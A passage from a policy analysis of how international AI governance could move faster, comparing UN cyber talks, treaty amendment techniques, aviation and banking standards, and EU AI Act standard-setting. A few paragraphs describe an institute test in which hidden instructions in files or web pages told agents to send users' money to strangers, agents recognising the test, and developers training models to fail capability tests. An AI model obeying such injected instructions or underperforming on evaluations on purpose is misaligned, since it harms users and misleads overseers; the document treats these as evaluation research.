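His idea is sound, but the schedule makes it difficult. The Panel's next annual report is due in time for the May meeting. If it again appears only days beforehand, the consultations will already be over and will have relied on figures from May 2026. A short update in January or February, with new capability figures and a list of changes since July, would help negotiators more than a longer report in late April. The resolution lets the Panel issue a brief whenever it considers one necessary.

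Tying the Panel more closely to negotiations also carries a risk. Once governments expect its findings to determine the agenda, they have more reason to pressure its members or fight over who replaces them when their terms end in February 2029. They may be able to act sooner, because the Assembly can decide at the September 2027 review whether the Panel continues under its present terms.

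## Can a mandate adapt without being renegotiated?

A UN forum can take up a new subject without a new mandate if its existing one is broad enough and somebody has the authority to set the agenda. Changing a rule is harder. Some treaties let their members change rules within months, by majority vote or by counting silence as consent, but governments had to join those treaties first. Frontier AI has no such treaty, so these techniques could speed up amendments to a rule but not agreement on the original.

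### The Global Mechanism's first year

The UN's main attempt at an adaptable mandate is the Global Mechanism, the permanent cyber forum that began work in 2026. It runs in five-year cycles, each with two two-year phases followed by a review conference, according to Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026). States can discuss issues and make recommendations in two thematic groups, but they can adopt texts only at the yearly plenary. The first review conference, due in 2030, may change how the forum works, but EU Cyber Direct points out that the forum will continue whatever the outcome. Every decision needs consensus, so any state can block changes to the present arrangements.

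The March session ended without an agenda for July because governments disagreed over the wording of one item. Russia and Iran wanted it to match one paragraph of the agreed terms, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. The European Union and Canada replied that singling out one paragraph would reopen those terms. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, then consulted governments for months. In July they adopted one agenda for both 2026 and 2027, which should prevent the same dispute next year.

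In March, states disagreed over whether López, the chair, could appoint the thematic groups' leaders without consensus. Russia argued that the appointees would handle political questions, and Iran argued that negotiators had deliberately removed this power from an early draft. López made the appointments anyway at the end of June, choosing facilitators from Australia and Egypt for the group on threats and from Malaysia and the Netherlands for the group on capacity-building. The appointments stood, although the United Nations transcript shows that Nicaragua, speaking also for Russia, China, Iran and four other states, dissociated itself from the procedure and refused to treat it as a precedent.

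This was probably the forum's most useful adaptation so far. The consensus rule covers decisions by the Mechanism, and López treated the appointments as her own decisions, so the objectors would have needed everyone's agreement to reverse them. This may cause problems later, because the plenary can't adopt the groups' recommendations without the agreement of those eight states.

López also promised to propose topics for the groups by late August. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary of the July session, gives the first group's subject as emerging threats and the effects of technological developments on critical infrastructure. That subject could include AI, although it doesn't mention AI explicitly. UNIDIR also notes a wish to avoid duplicating talks on AI governance elsewhere, so the group may discuss AI-assisted attacks but not the models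 themselves.

Even without objections, the process takes about a year from the first discussion to an agreed text. Governments raised AI in July 2026, the group is due to discuss its topic in December, and any recommendation must wait for the 2027 plenary. At METR's latest rate, AI time horizons would grow tenfold in that time.

The forum has also shut out many of the people who could help it follow new technology. Under the rules published by UNODA, a state that blocks an outside applicant doesn't have to give reasons, and an organisation that gets in keeps its access for the whole five-year cycle. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, argue that excluding 50 of the 92 applicants hurts poorer governments most, because rich ones can consult their own companies. Both have an interest, since their own organisations were among the 50. But New Zealand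 made a similar point to the plenary in July, saying that a small and remote country does not always have such expertise within reach.

Russia made most of the objections, but the European Union also blocked Positive Technologies, a Russian cybersecurity company linked to a group under EU sanctions, and published its reasons. Canada and Britain say excluded organisations can still take part in the thematic groups because those meetings are informal. China and Iran want the plenary's rules to apply there too. China argues that states will not trust the groups' results if the groups follow different procedures. The meetings that open on 7 December will be the first test of which position holds in practice.

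### What a permanent forum gives up

EU Cyber Direct sees a trade-off in making the forum permanent. A permanent forum can revise its priorities as technology changes, while a temporary group tends to fix them when it begins. But a permanent forum can also put decisions off until next year, and EU Cyber Direct attributes the old working group's results to the pressure to agree before time ran out.

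The old working group also added ransomware and AI to its list of threats, so broad wording in the mandate seems to matter at least as much as permanence.

Deadlines have a mixed record too. The expert group of 2014–15 reached agreement under one, but the next group failed to. In the autonomous weapons talks of November 2026, the deadline produced a much weaker text. A deadline pushes governments to produce something, though not necessarily something better than they would have accepted a year later. A permanent forum at least saves governments from arguing about its successor, which took up nearly seven years of the earlier talks.

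Governments could set deadlines inside the permanent forum. In March, Colombia proposed time limits and measurable results for each thematic group, with the first group taking one subject at a time. It also wanted reports to separate recommendations that everyone accepts from those still under discussion. Digital Watch describes the reaction as broadly positive, but states made no decision. Under such a plan, a group could be given a year to study AI-assisted attacks and report back, without putting the forum's future at risk.

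### Framework conventions and later protocols

A framework convention is a treaty that states general duties and leaves the details to later agreements, usually called protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, consider whether one would suit AI. They write that such a treaty usually includes a statement of objectives, broad commitments, and permanent bodies such as a regular conference of the members. The members then negotiate protocols with specific duties, and each government decides separately whether to join each one.

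Agreeing on general aims now lets governments write the technical rules for a fast-changing technology later, when they know more. A single detailed treaty might instead lock in today's understanding for decades, because large treaties are hard to amend.

The second step can be very slow. The UN climate convention took effect in 1994, but the Kyoto Protocol followed in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. The biodiversity convention took effect in 1993, and its first two protocols in 2003 and 2014. The ozone treaties were much faster. Governments agreed on the Vienna Convention in March 1985 and its Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and the protocol took effect less than four months after the convention did.

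Villalobos and Maas also acknowledge that a state can accept the vague convention and refuse the protocol that gives it substance. The United States did this on climate, joining the 1992 convention but never ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whom they cite, adds that governments often choose a framework because they are already deadlocked, and then face the same deadlock when they start on the protocols.

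To reduce these problems, Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid convention that would cover AI broadly but include detailed duties and a way to verify them where governments already agree. It would list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with dates, and could reserve some market access or other benefits for countries that comply.

A duty to negotiate doesn't guarantee a result. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has obliged its members to pursue nuclear disarmament talks in good faith since 1970, but its five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons. The hybrid also depends on more common ground than governments have shown recently. Villalobos and Maas suggest red lines as an area of growing agreement, but governments have not agreed on any for frontier AI. The economic incentives look more promising, because they give reluctant governments a reason to join regardless of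 how they view the risks.

### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its members can change it in two main ways. An amendment, which they have used to add new groups of chemicals, binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment changes figures, such as the date by which production must end, for a chemical already covered, and binds every member without ratification.

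Article 2(9) of the protocol sets out the steps for an adjustment. The secretariat sends the proposal to all members at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. Members must try to reach consensus at the meeting. If they can't, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the change, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries that get extra time under the protocol and a majority of the other members. The new figures normally take effect six months after formal notice goes out, even for members that voted no.

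Members of the Montreal Protocol used both adjustment and amendment at a meeting in London in June 1990. The original protocol had only required them to halve their use of the main CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and the adjustment took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later. They also adopted an amendment adding other chemicals, including the solvent carbon tetrachloride. The amendment needed ratifications and took effect on 10 August 1992, more than two years after the meeting. By then the members were preparing to tighten the CFC deadline again, and that November they brought it forward to 1996 for developed countries.

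Members of the Montreal Protocol have so far agreed on adjustments by consensus, without using their power to vote. That power may still have helped, because a government that can lose a vote gains less by holding out. But the ozone talks also had advantages that AI talks lack. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, scientists could measure the gases in the atmosphere, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries with the costs.

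An AI treaty with an adjustment clause could let its members lower a limit on computing power or replace an outdated test within a year. But the United States and China would first have to let other countries vote on limits for American and Chinese companies. The United States rejected central international control of AI in 2025, so it would probably refuse. A government that accepted the clause could still leave the treaty after losing an important vote.

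### Tacit acceptance in shipping

Shipping treaties deal with a different cause of delay, the failure of governments to ratify changes they don't oppose. The 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, required two-thirds of its members to formally accept each amendment. The amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 never took effect because too few governments formally accepted them.

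The 1974 version counts silence as consent. For most of the technical rules, Article VIII works as follows:

1. The members adopt an amendment by two-thirds of those present and voting, with at least a third of all members present.
2. Governments then have two years to object, or a shorter period of at least one year if the members so decide.
3. The amendment fails if more than a third of the members object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
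4. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every member that hasn't objected.

The treaty has close to 170 members, so defeating an amendment by numbers alone takes nearly 60 objections. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the members used this procedure to introduce new security rules for ships and ports. They adopted the rules in December 2002 and gave governments until 1 January 2004 to object. The rules took effect on 1 July 2004, less than nineteen months after adoption.

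Tacit acceptance removes the wait for ratification, but a majority still has to adopt the amendment. In October 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, met to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions under another treaty with this procedure. The United States threatened supporters with penalties including visa restrictions and port fees, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

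If an AI treaty copied the tonnage rule using computing power, the United States could defeat any amendment on its own. It had about three-quarters of the total performance in a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers by the research group Epoch AI. Even without that rule, the United States or China could exempt itself by objecting, which would undermine most limits on frontier models. Tacit acceptance is better suited to changes that few governments oppose, such as a new format for incident reports. Aviation standards presume consent in a similar way.

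### Exit conditions for a limit on frontier AI

Governments may also refuse a limit because they can't see how it would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement among NATO members and China to cap the computing power used to train a model. They would raise the cap in stages as they became better able to manage the risks. The agreement would either set the conditions for raising it in advance or provide a way to settle them later.

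Such conditions have little precedent. Finke examines eight cases from arms control and environmental law, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and finds that none defines a success that would end the whole treaty. Most set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to withdraw from its treaty with Russia limiting missile defences.

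Finke rates possible conditions for lifting the cap on how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily members can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. No condition does well on all four. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but unrelated to the risk. Progress in AI safety and in society's preparedness would be a more accurate guide, but experts don't agree on how much is enough. Members could also wait for a period with few AI incidents, but somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. A safe period under the cap is also weak evidence of what would happen without it.

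Finke therefore recommends postponing part of the decision. The cap would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising it. If members couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose this figure because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The notice period should leave members enough time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

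The plan is weakest at the end of the fifth year. As Finke describes it, the cap expires then unless the members agree to extend it, so a government that wanted to end the cap could reject every proposed condition and wait. A veto would therefore remove the existing rule, whereas in most UN talks it keeps the rule in place. Finke suggests that agreement among a named subset of members could be enough to move to the next phase, but this would help only if the other members accepted being outvoted.

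Like the EU's computing-power threshold, a fixed cap would become looser as training grew more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, the cap would loosen by a factor of 32 over five years. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under the cap, but the proposal only sets conditions for raising it. The members would also need a quick way to lower it, and a Montreal-style adjustment would be the obvious choice.

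### A trigger clause and where it could fail

A trigger clause sets in advance what happens when a measurement reaches a certain level, so governments don't have to start negotiating then. Finke thinks limits based on an AI system's abilities may be possible, since they would address the danger directly, but sees no definition of those abilities yet that would withstand deliberate evasion.

Suppose a treaty named one simulated attack on a company network as its test. If approved institutes in two member countries both found that a model completed the attack without human help in at least half of its attempts, a one-year ban would begin seven days later. During that year, no developer in a member country could publish the weights of that model or of any other model that passed the test. Members could lift the ban early by a two-thirds vote.

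The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview would have met this condition on one of AISI's simulated attacks, which it completed in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in 3 of 10 attempts and would not have met the condition. The clause would therefore have been in force before developers of open-weight models, whom it would mainly affect, caught up with Mythos Preview.

Ten attempts are too few for such an important decision. A model that succeeds 30% of the time in the long run has a 15% chance of reaching five successes in ten, while one that succeeds 60% of the time has a 17% chance of falling short. Requiring 25 successes in fifty attempts would reduce these chances to less than 1% and about 6%. One long simulated attack with a Claude model cost about $85, so fifty would cost around $4,250, which makes this problem cheaper to fix than some others.

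Governments would first have to agree on who does the measuring. The United States and China would each have to accept findings from an institute abroad, and their developers would have to hand over models before release. If the treaty required the home government to confirm the result, that government could prevent the ban by doing nothing.

Developers would also have reasons to manipulate the result. A company could train its model to fail or refuse the test, and users could restore the ability after downloading the weights. A model that has seen the test during training may instead score well without being better at real attacks. Institutes can reduce both problems by keeping the details secret and varying the test, but then governments have to accept a result that they can't fully check and that could be worth billions to their companies.

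The veto could return when the treaty's test needs updating. AISI's longest hacking tasks are already too easy for Mythos Preview, so almost every new model may soon pass a test that separates dangerous models from others today. If approving a harder test takes consensus, one government can block it, leaving a treaty that bans far too much or, once members tire of the obsolete test, bans nothing. The members would need a voting procedure to keep the test up to date, as the Chemical Weapons Convention has for its lists of chemicals.

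### Which techniques need a treaty first?

Protocols, adjustments and tacit acceptance all depend on an existing treaty. An adjustment can bind a government that voted against it only because that government agreed to the procedure when it joined. The members of the older treaties had to wait before they could use these techniques:

| Technique | Treaty | From adoption of the treaty until it took effect | One later change, from adoption until it took effect |
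|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | UN climate convention | 1 year 10 months (1992–1994) | 7 years 2 months (Kyoto Protocol, 1997–2005) |
| Adjustment | Montreal Protocol | 1 year 3 months (1987–1989) | 8 months (CFC phase-out, 1990–1991) |
| Tacit acceptance | SOLAS | 5 years 7 months (1974–1980) | Under 19 months (port security, 2002–2004) |

These periods leave out the negotiations before adoption. Even the 1974 version of SOLAS, which its members designed partly to make changes faster, did not take effect for more than five years.

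No existing AI treaty could easily serve as the base for a global one. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024. Villalobos and Maas point out that it makes exceptions for national security, defence and work done before a system's deployment, where many of the concerns about frontier models arise. In addition, certain countries can join only if the existing members agree unanimously.

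A rule that only triggers a meeting needs no treaty. The General Assembly already has such a rule, which requires a special session within fifteen days if a majority of members request one. The states in the Global Mechanism could adopt a similar rule for AI, requiring the chair to hold an online meeting within thirty days of a joint warning from three national testing institutes. Under that rule, if the institutes had issued a warning when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, governments would have met by 7 May instead of 20 July. States would have had to agree on the rule by consensus beforehand, but they could not have vetoed the meeting.

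## Can technical detail be handed to expert bodies?

Governments can shorten a negotiation by agreeing only on the aims and letting a technical body write and revise the details. Civil aviation has worked this way since the 1940s, and its standards usually take about two years. For AI, delegation has worked best inside the EU, where a law had already set the aims. It has accomplished much less internationally because governments haven't agreed on what the experts should achieve.

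### How aviation standards change

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. The treaty itself contains mostly general duties. The detail is in 19 annexes and six sets of procedures, which together hold more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices. A change usually goes through five steps:

1. A government, an industry group or an ICAO body proposes it, and a panel of specialists drafts the text.
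2. The Air Navigation Commission reviews the draft and sends it to all member states and interested organisations, which usually have three months to comment.
3. The ICAO Council adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote. The Council has 36 states, which the members elect every three years, as IFATCA's *How ICAO works*, a guide from the air traffic controllers' federation, explains. Adoption therefore takes 24 votes.
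4. The standard becomes effective after at least three months, unless a majority of all the members register their disapproval.
5. A state that does not intend to comply notifies ICAO of the difference, and ICAO informs the others.

Steps 4 and 5 save the most time. As in the shipping treaties, silence counts as consent, so stopping a standard after adoption would take objections from 97 governments. A government that dislikes a standard can notify a difference, so it has less reason to oppose the text that applies to everyone else. Other countries then know what to expect from its airlines and airports.

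ICAO's figure of two years covers the time from first proposal to adoption, but the organisation can move faster when a proposal is urgent. In February 2016 the Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger planes because of the fire risk, and the ban took effect on 1 April. Airlines often need years to prepare for a new standard, however. After Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, the Council took 20 months to adopt a standard for tracking aircraft over oceans. The standard did not apply until November 2018.

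Two years would still be slow for a rule based on AI capabilities. The delay is tolerable in aviation because aircraft change slowly and regulators must approve a new type before it carries passengers.

### Bank capital: agreement without legal force

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision works without a treaty. The central banks of the Group of Ten rich countries set it up in 1974, after a German bank failed and left foreign banks unpaid. Its members are now 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. They decide by consensus, and their standards have no legal force in a jurisdiction until it writes them into its own rules.

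The committee's best-known standard, from July 1988, limits how much a bank can lend with borrowed money. The bank's capital, mostly its shareholders' money, must satisfy

capital ≥ 8% × (the sum of each asset × its risk weight)

Loans to companies had a weight of 100%, home mortgages 50% and most rich countries' government bonds 0%. A bank with $100 million in company loans therefore needed $8 million in capital, and a bank with the same amount in mortgages needed $4 million. Almost every country with internationally active banks eventually adopted the rule, including many with no seat on the committee.

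The committee could also act quickly after a shock. It agreed on much stricter rules, known as Basel III, in 2010, two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. But its members have been slow to put the standards into practice. They completed the package in December 2017 and meant to apply it from January 2022. The EU began applying most of it only in January 2025, and the United States had not done so by the end of that year.

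The Basel Committee is further evidence that a body can reach agreement under a consensus rule. Its members are specialists with similar jobs, and each had a reason to want the others to follow the same standard, because a country that raised capital requirements alone would put its own banks at a disadvantage. The standard was voluntary, so it didn't need ratification, but any government could later delay implementing it.

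### Why the EU's AI standards ran late

The EU AI Act delegates in a similar way. Its legislators wrote general requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure, and left the technical detail to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Once the European Commission lists one of their standards in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume they meet the matching legal requirement unless there is evidence that they don't.

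The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025). They approved the first standard in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert reports that it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, almost three and a half years after the request. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organises, documents and checks its work. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) mentions as part of the same set, were still unfinished in October.

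In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amending regulation that postponed its rules for high-risk AI. It gave the late technical standards as one reason, along with late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. The rules for uses such as hiring and policing moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products such as lifts moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

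The EU legislated quickly once it had decided to postpone. The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, and Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original rules would have applied (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that finishing the standards would not solve this.

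### Why the code of practice was faster

For general-purpose models, the EU used a code of practice instead of standards. The European Commission held the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants, and published a first draft 45 days later. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code*. It was about ten weeks late, but drafting took just over nine months.

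| | Standards for high-risk systems | Code for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | Committees of experts sent by national standards bodies | 13 independent experts, with comments from over 1,400 participants |
| Who had to accept it | National standards bodies, through rounds of comments and voting | The AI Office and member states, which judged whether it was adequate |
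| What it covers | Ten subjects, for systems in many different industries | Transparency, copyright and safety, for a few dozen developers at most |
| Time taken | Nearly 3½ years for the first standard to take legal effect | Just over 9 months for the whole code |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity | Companies may use it to show compliance, but without that presumption |

The decision procedure explains part of the difference. The 13 experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office could hear an objection and still keep their wording, because none of the 1,400 participants had a veto. Standards committees, by contrast, seek broad agreement among people whose employers and governments want different things.

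The code was also much easier to agree on because it left the most difficult decision, how much risk is acceptable, to the companies instead of setting one limit for every developer. Its safety chapter asks each company that builds the most capable models to write its own framework, define levels of risk and explain which ones it would accept.

The timing of the two requests also mattered. The Commission requested the standards while legislators were still negotiating the Act, which was published 14 months later, so the standards bodies had to start writing detail for aims that could still change. The code's authors began after the Act was in force.

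Weaker legal force probably helped too, since a company has less reason to fight over a text it can decline to sign. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter, though the Act's legal duties apply to both. But weaker legal force can't be the main explanation, because ICAO's standards carry a treaty obligation and still usually take only two years.

### The network of AI institutes

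The closest thing to an international technical body for frontier AI is a network of government testing institutes. Its members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

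The network's membership has stayed the same. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members in July 2026 as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The network's members test models themselves, whereas the UN's Scientific Panel summarises research.

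AI safety institutes have published three joint testing exercises. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, American, British and Singaporean staff ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public tests in October and November 2024 and recorded the settings and prompts they chose. They wanted to learn how these choices change the results, because a score means little if another laboratory can't reproduce it.

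A larger exercise in 2025 tested whether models' safeguards hold up in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on nine languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. Models behaved acceptably about 99% of the time in the categories where they did best.

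AI agents did much worse in a test whose first results came out in July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how two models were tested in nine languages on 156 tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information. Some tasks asked the agent directly for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless in themselves, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The larger model passed an average of 46% of the tasks and the smaller one 23%.

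These figures don't measure the share of tasks on which the agents behaved safely. An agent could fail an innocent task by refusing it or, in some cases, because it couldn't use the tools, and about 30% of innocent tasks in English went wrong in execution. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. Seah and colleagues treat the exercise mainly as a study of how to test agents, which seems right given how much they learned about the method.

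In one example, two other AI models acted as judges, and their verdicts were compared with those of human reviewers. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The judges were usually too lenient. Sometimes an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, which the humans counted as a failure and a judge counted as a pass.

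The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026, 20 months after the network was founded. The guide covers tests that a computer marks, but not tests of agents, of safeguards or of how likely a model is to misbehave. The omitted tests cover much of what governments most want to know about frontier AI. The network's members plan to concentrate on agents next.

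An individual institute can work quickly, as AISI did when it tested Claude Mythos Preview within weeks. But ten governments took longer to agree on the guide's common method than the 2014–15 expert group took to write the eleven cyber norms, even though the guide is voluntary and technical and builds on an American draft.

### Four conditions for saving time

Delegation seems to save time when governments agree on the aim, experts can measure progress towards it, governments trust those experts, and somebody can enforce the result. Aviation comes close to meeting all four conditions, while frontier AI meets each only in part.

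Governments can hand technical detail to experts more easily when they agree on the aim. Every government wants planes to land safely, partly because its own citizens are on board. Governments have also endorsed "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but a technical committee can't tell from that phrase whether to limit the most capable models or merely describe them. Experts asked to write a limit would have to settle the dispute between China and the United States over how far to govern AI globally, or wait for governments to do so. Measuring models in the same way is a much less controversial aim, which is probably why the network chose it.

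Air traffic controllers can measure the distance between two planes, and bank supervisors can calculate a capital ratio, although people may dispute the risk weights. AI has one quantity that is similarly easy to calculate, the computing power used in training, but the EU's experience shows that it is a poor measure of danger.

Direct tests are closer to what governments care about but less precise. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 46% and it attempts 156 independent tasks. The standard error is

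√(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.04

so the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to separate the two models in the agent test, whose averages were 23 points apart, but not to enforce a rule that draws the line at 50%. More tasks would narrow the margin. They would not correct a judge that is consistently too lenient, or an agent that behaves differently because it has recognised the test.

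Governments nominate ICAO's commissioners, but ICAO expects them to act independently and in the interest of aviation as a whole, which is one way to build trust in experts. The AI institutes, by contrast, are parts of governments. The American institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to NIST (2026), the agency that houses it. Its measurements may still be right, but China would be very unlikely to accept them as the basis for a limit on Chinese models while China has no seat in the network.

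Standards set by an expert body need someone to enforce them. In aviation, ICAO audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the United States and the EU can restrict flights by airlines from countries with poor oversight. If a government ignores a standard, its airlines may therefore lose access to valuable routes. The network of AI institutes has no comparable power.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Market access could give the EU leverage over AI companies, somewhat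 as landing rights give countries leverage over airlines, because American and Chinese companies have to follow EU rules if they want to sell there. The EU has much less leverage over a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, however dangerous the model is.

On this evidence, governments could delegate test methods and incident report formats to expert bodies now, because these need less agreement on aims and little enforcement. A binding limit on frontier models is a poor candidate for delegation until governments have decided what the limit should prevent.

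### Are the experts making political choices?

Many apparently technical decisions are also decisions about values. The 0% risk weight for government bonds looked like a judgment about risk, but it also made it cheaper for governments to borrow from banks. When Greece ran out of money in 2010, European banks held large amounts of Greek bonds and had set aside little or no capital against them.

The agent test involved smaller choices of the same kind. The institutes had to decide whether an agent should send a doctor a patient's personal details without removing the name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Engineers have no special authority on either question. The problem is greater for the EU's high-risk standards, which are meant to help protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination.

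One reply is that legislators make the same choices less openly when they write a vague rule and leave companies to interpret it. A better reply is to separate measuring risk from deciding how much is acceptable. Experts can report that a model completes a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and how uncertain that figure is, while governments decide whether that rate is too high. This protects the experts' authority but leaves the slowest decision to negotiators.

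### Do companies gain too much influence?

Companies often know more about the technology than the officials who regulate it, and they can afford to send people to every meeting. This can lead to rules that favor them, as bank supervisors learned. Under the 2004 Basel rules, large banks could estimate many of their own risks with internal models, as the industry had pressed for. A lower estimate meant that a bank needed less capital. In 2017 the Basel Committee restricted the practice by requiring a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the figure under the standard method.

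AI regulators depend on companies even more, because a developer controls access to its unreleased models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research showing that evaluators who rely on a company's computers or models may avoid findings that could make them lose access, even if nobody asks them to. The EU's code lets companies define which risks they will accept, so it has some of the weakness of the banks' internal models.

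However, excluding companies would make the rules worse, since the people who build a system usually know best where it might fail. ICAO admits industry observers but leaves adoption to governments. CEN and CENELEC also involved ANEC, a consumer organisation, in drafting the quality-management standard from the beginning. An AI body could require a minimum set of outside tests that no company's own framework could replace, similar to the floor in banking. The Commission's new power to evaluate models itself makes this possible in the EU.

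### Who is missing from the room?

A small technical body can work faster than the UN partly because most countries don't belong to it. The AI network has ten members, nine of them rich, and membership doesn't guarantee much control. Adan and colleagues examined each member's role in the three joint tests. The institutes that led a test also ran the models. For the agent test, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, translated material into Kiswahili and checked the results, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three tests.

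Canada, which is much richer, has no record of running one either. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that both countries may have chosen their roles and that the published reports may leave out some of their work, so the pattern is weaker evidence of exclusion than it first appears. The pattern still matters for independence, because a government that has only checked other people's results may be unable to repeat the test when a new model comes out.

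Wider participation takes time. For the agent test, the institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools, and translation errors made some of the tools fail. But testing in more languages also exposed a serious fault in the method, since the AI judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that tested only in English would have overestimated how far it could trust the AI judges.

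Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. ICAO has an easier way to protect countries outside its Council, which is to let every member comment on a draft before the Council votes. The AI network could likewise invite comments from non-members. A three-month comment round would have added little to the 20 months the network took to produce its first guide.

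## What should the UN do, and what should smaller groups of states do?

Small groups of states have agreed quickly on AI declarations but slowly on binding rules. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, wrote a code of conduct for AI developers in five months. The Council of Europe and its partners took almost five years to produce the first AI treaty, about as long as the UN spent on its cybercrime convention. Small groups, often called minilateral initiatives, still let governments choose whom they negotiate with. The UN has to include everyone, which slows it down but gives a voice to countries that no smaller group has invited.

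### How fast is the fast track?

The table compares four of these efforts with two texts from the UN system:

| Initiative | Time from launch to text | Who took part | Legal force | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | 5 months (May–October 2023) | 7 countries and the EU | Voluntary | 20 organisations had reported on their practices by spring 2025 |
| Bletchley summit | 5 months (June–November 2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Political declaration | A regular scientific report; more summits |
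| Council of Europe convention | 4 years 10 months (July 2019–May 2024) | 57 countries and the EU | Binding on those that ratify | Not in force at the end of June 2026 |
| US–China incident channel | 4 months (May–September 2026) | 2 countries | Parallel statements | No public rules for using it |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | 2 years (November 2019–November 2021) | 193 countries | Non-binding | Dozens of countries have assessed themselves against it |
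| First General Assembly resolution on AI | About 3 months (to March 2024) | 193 countries | Non-binding | Hard to trace |

The starting dates are debatable. The Council of Europe's work took about two years if we count only from spring 2022, when it launched the treaty talks. But the General Assembly was the quickest of the six, so a large membership doesn't prevent a fast declaration.

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) compares agreed texts from the UN, the G7, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and other bodies. It finds that they all present AI as the start of a new era, treat its spread as inevitable, and balance great opportunities against serious risks. Such declarations may be easy to agree on because a government can sign one without deciding which risks justify giving up which opportunities.

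### The Hiroshima process and the AI summits

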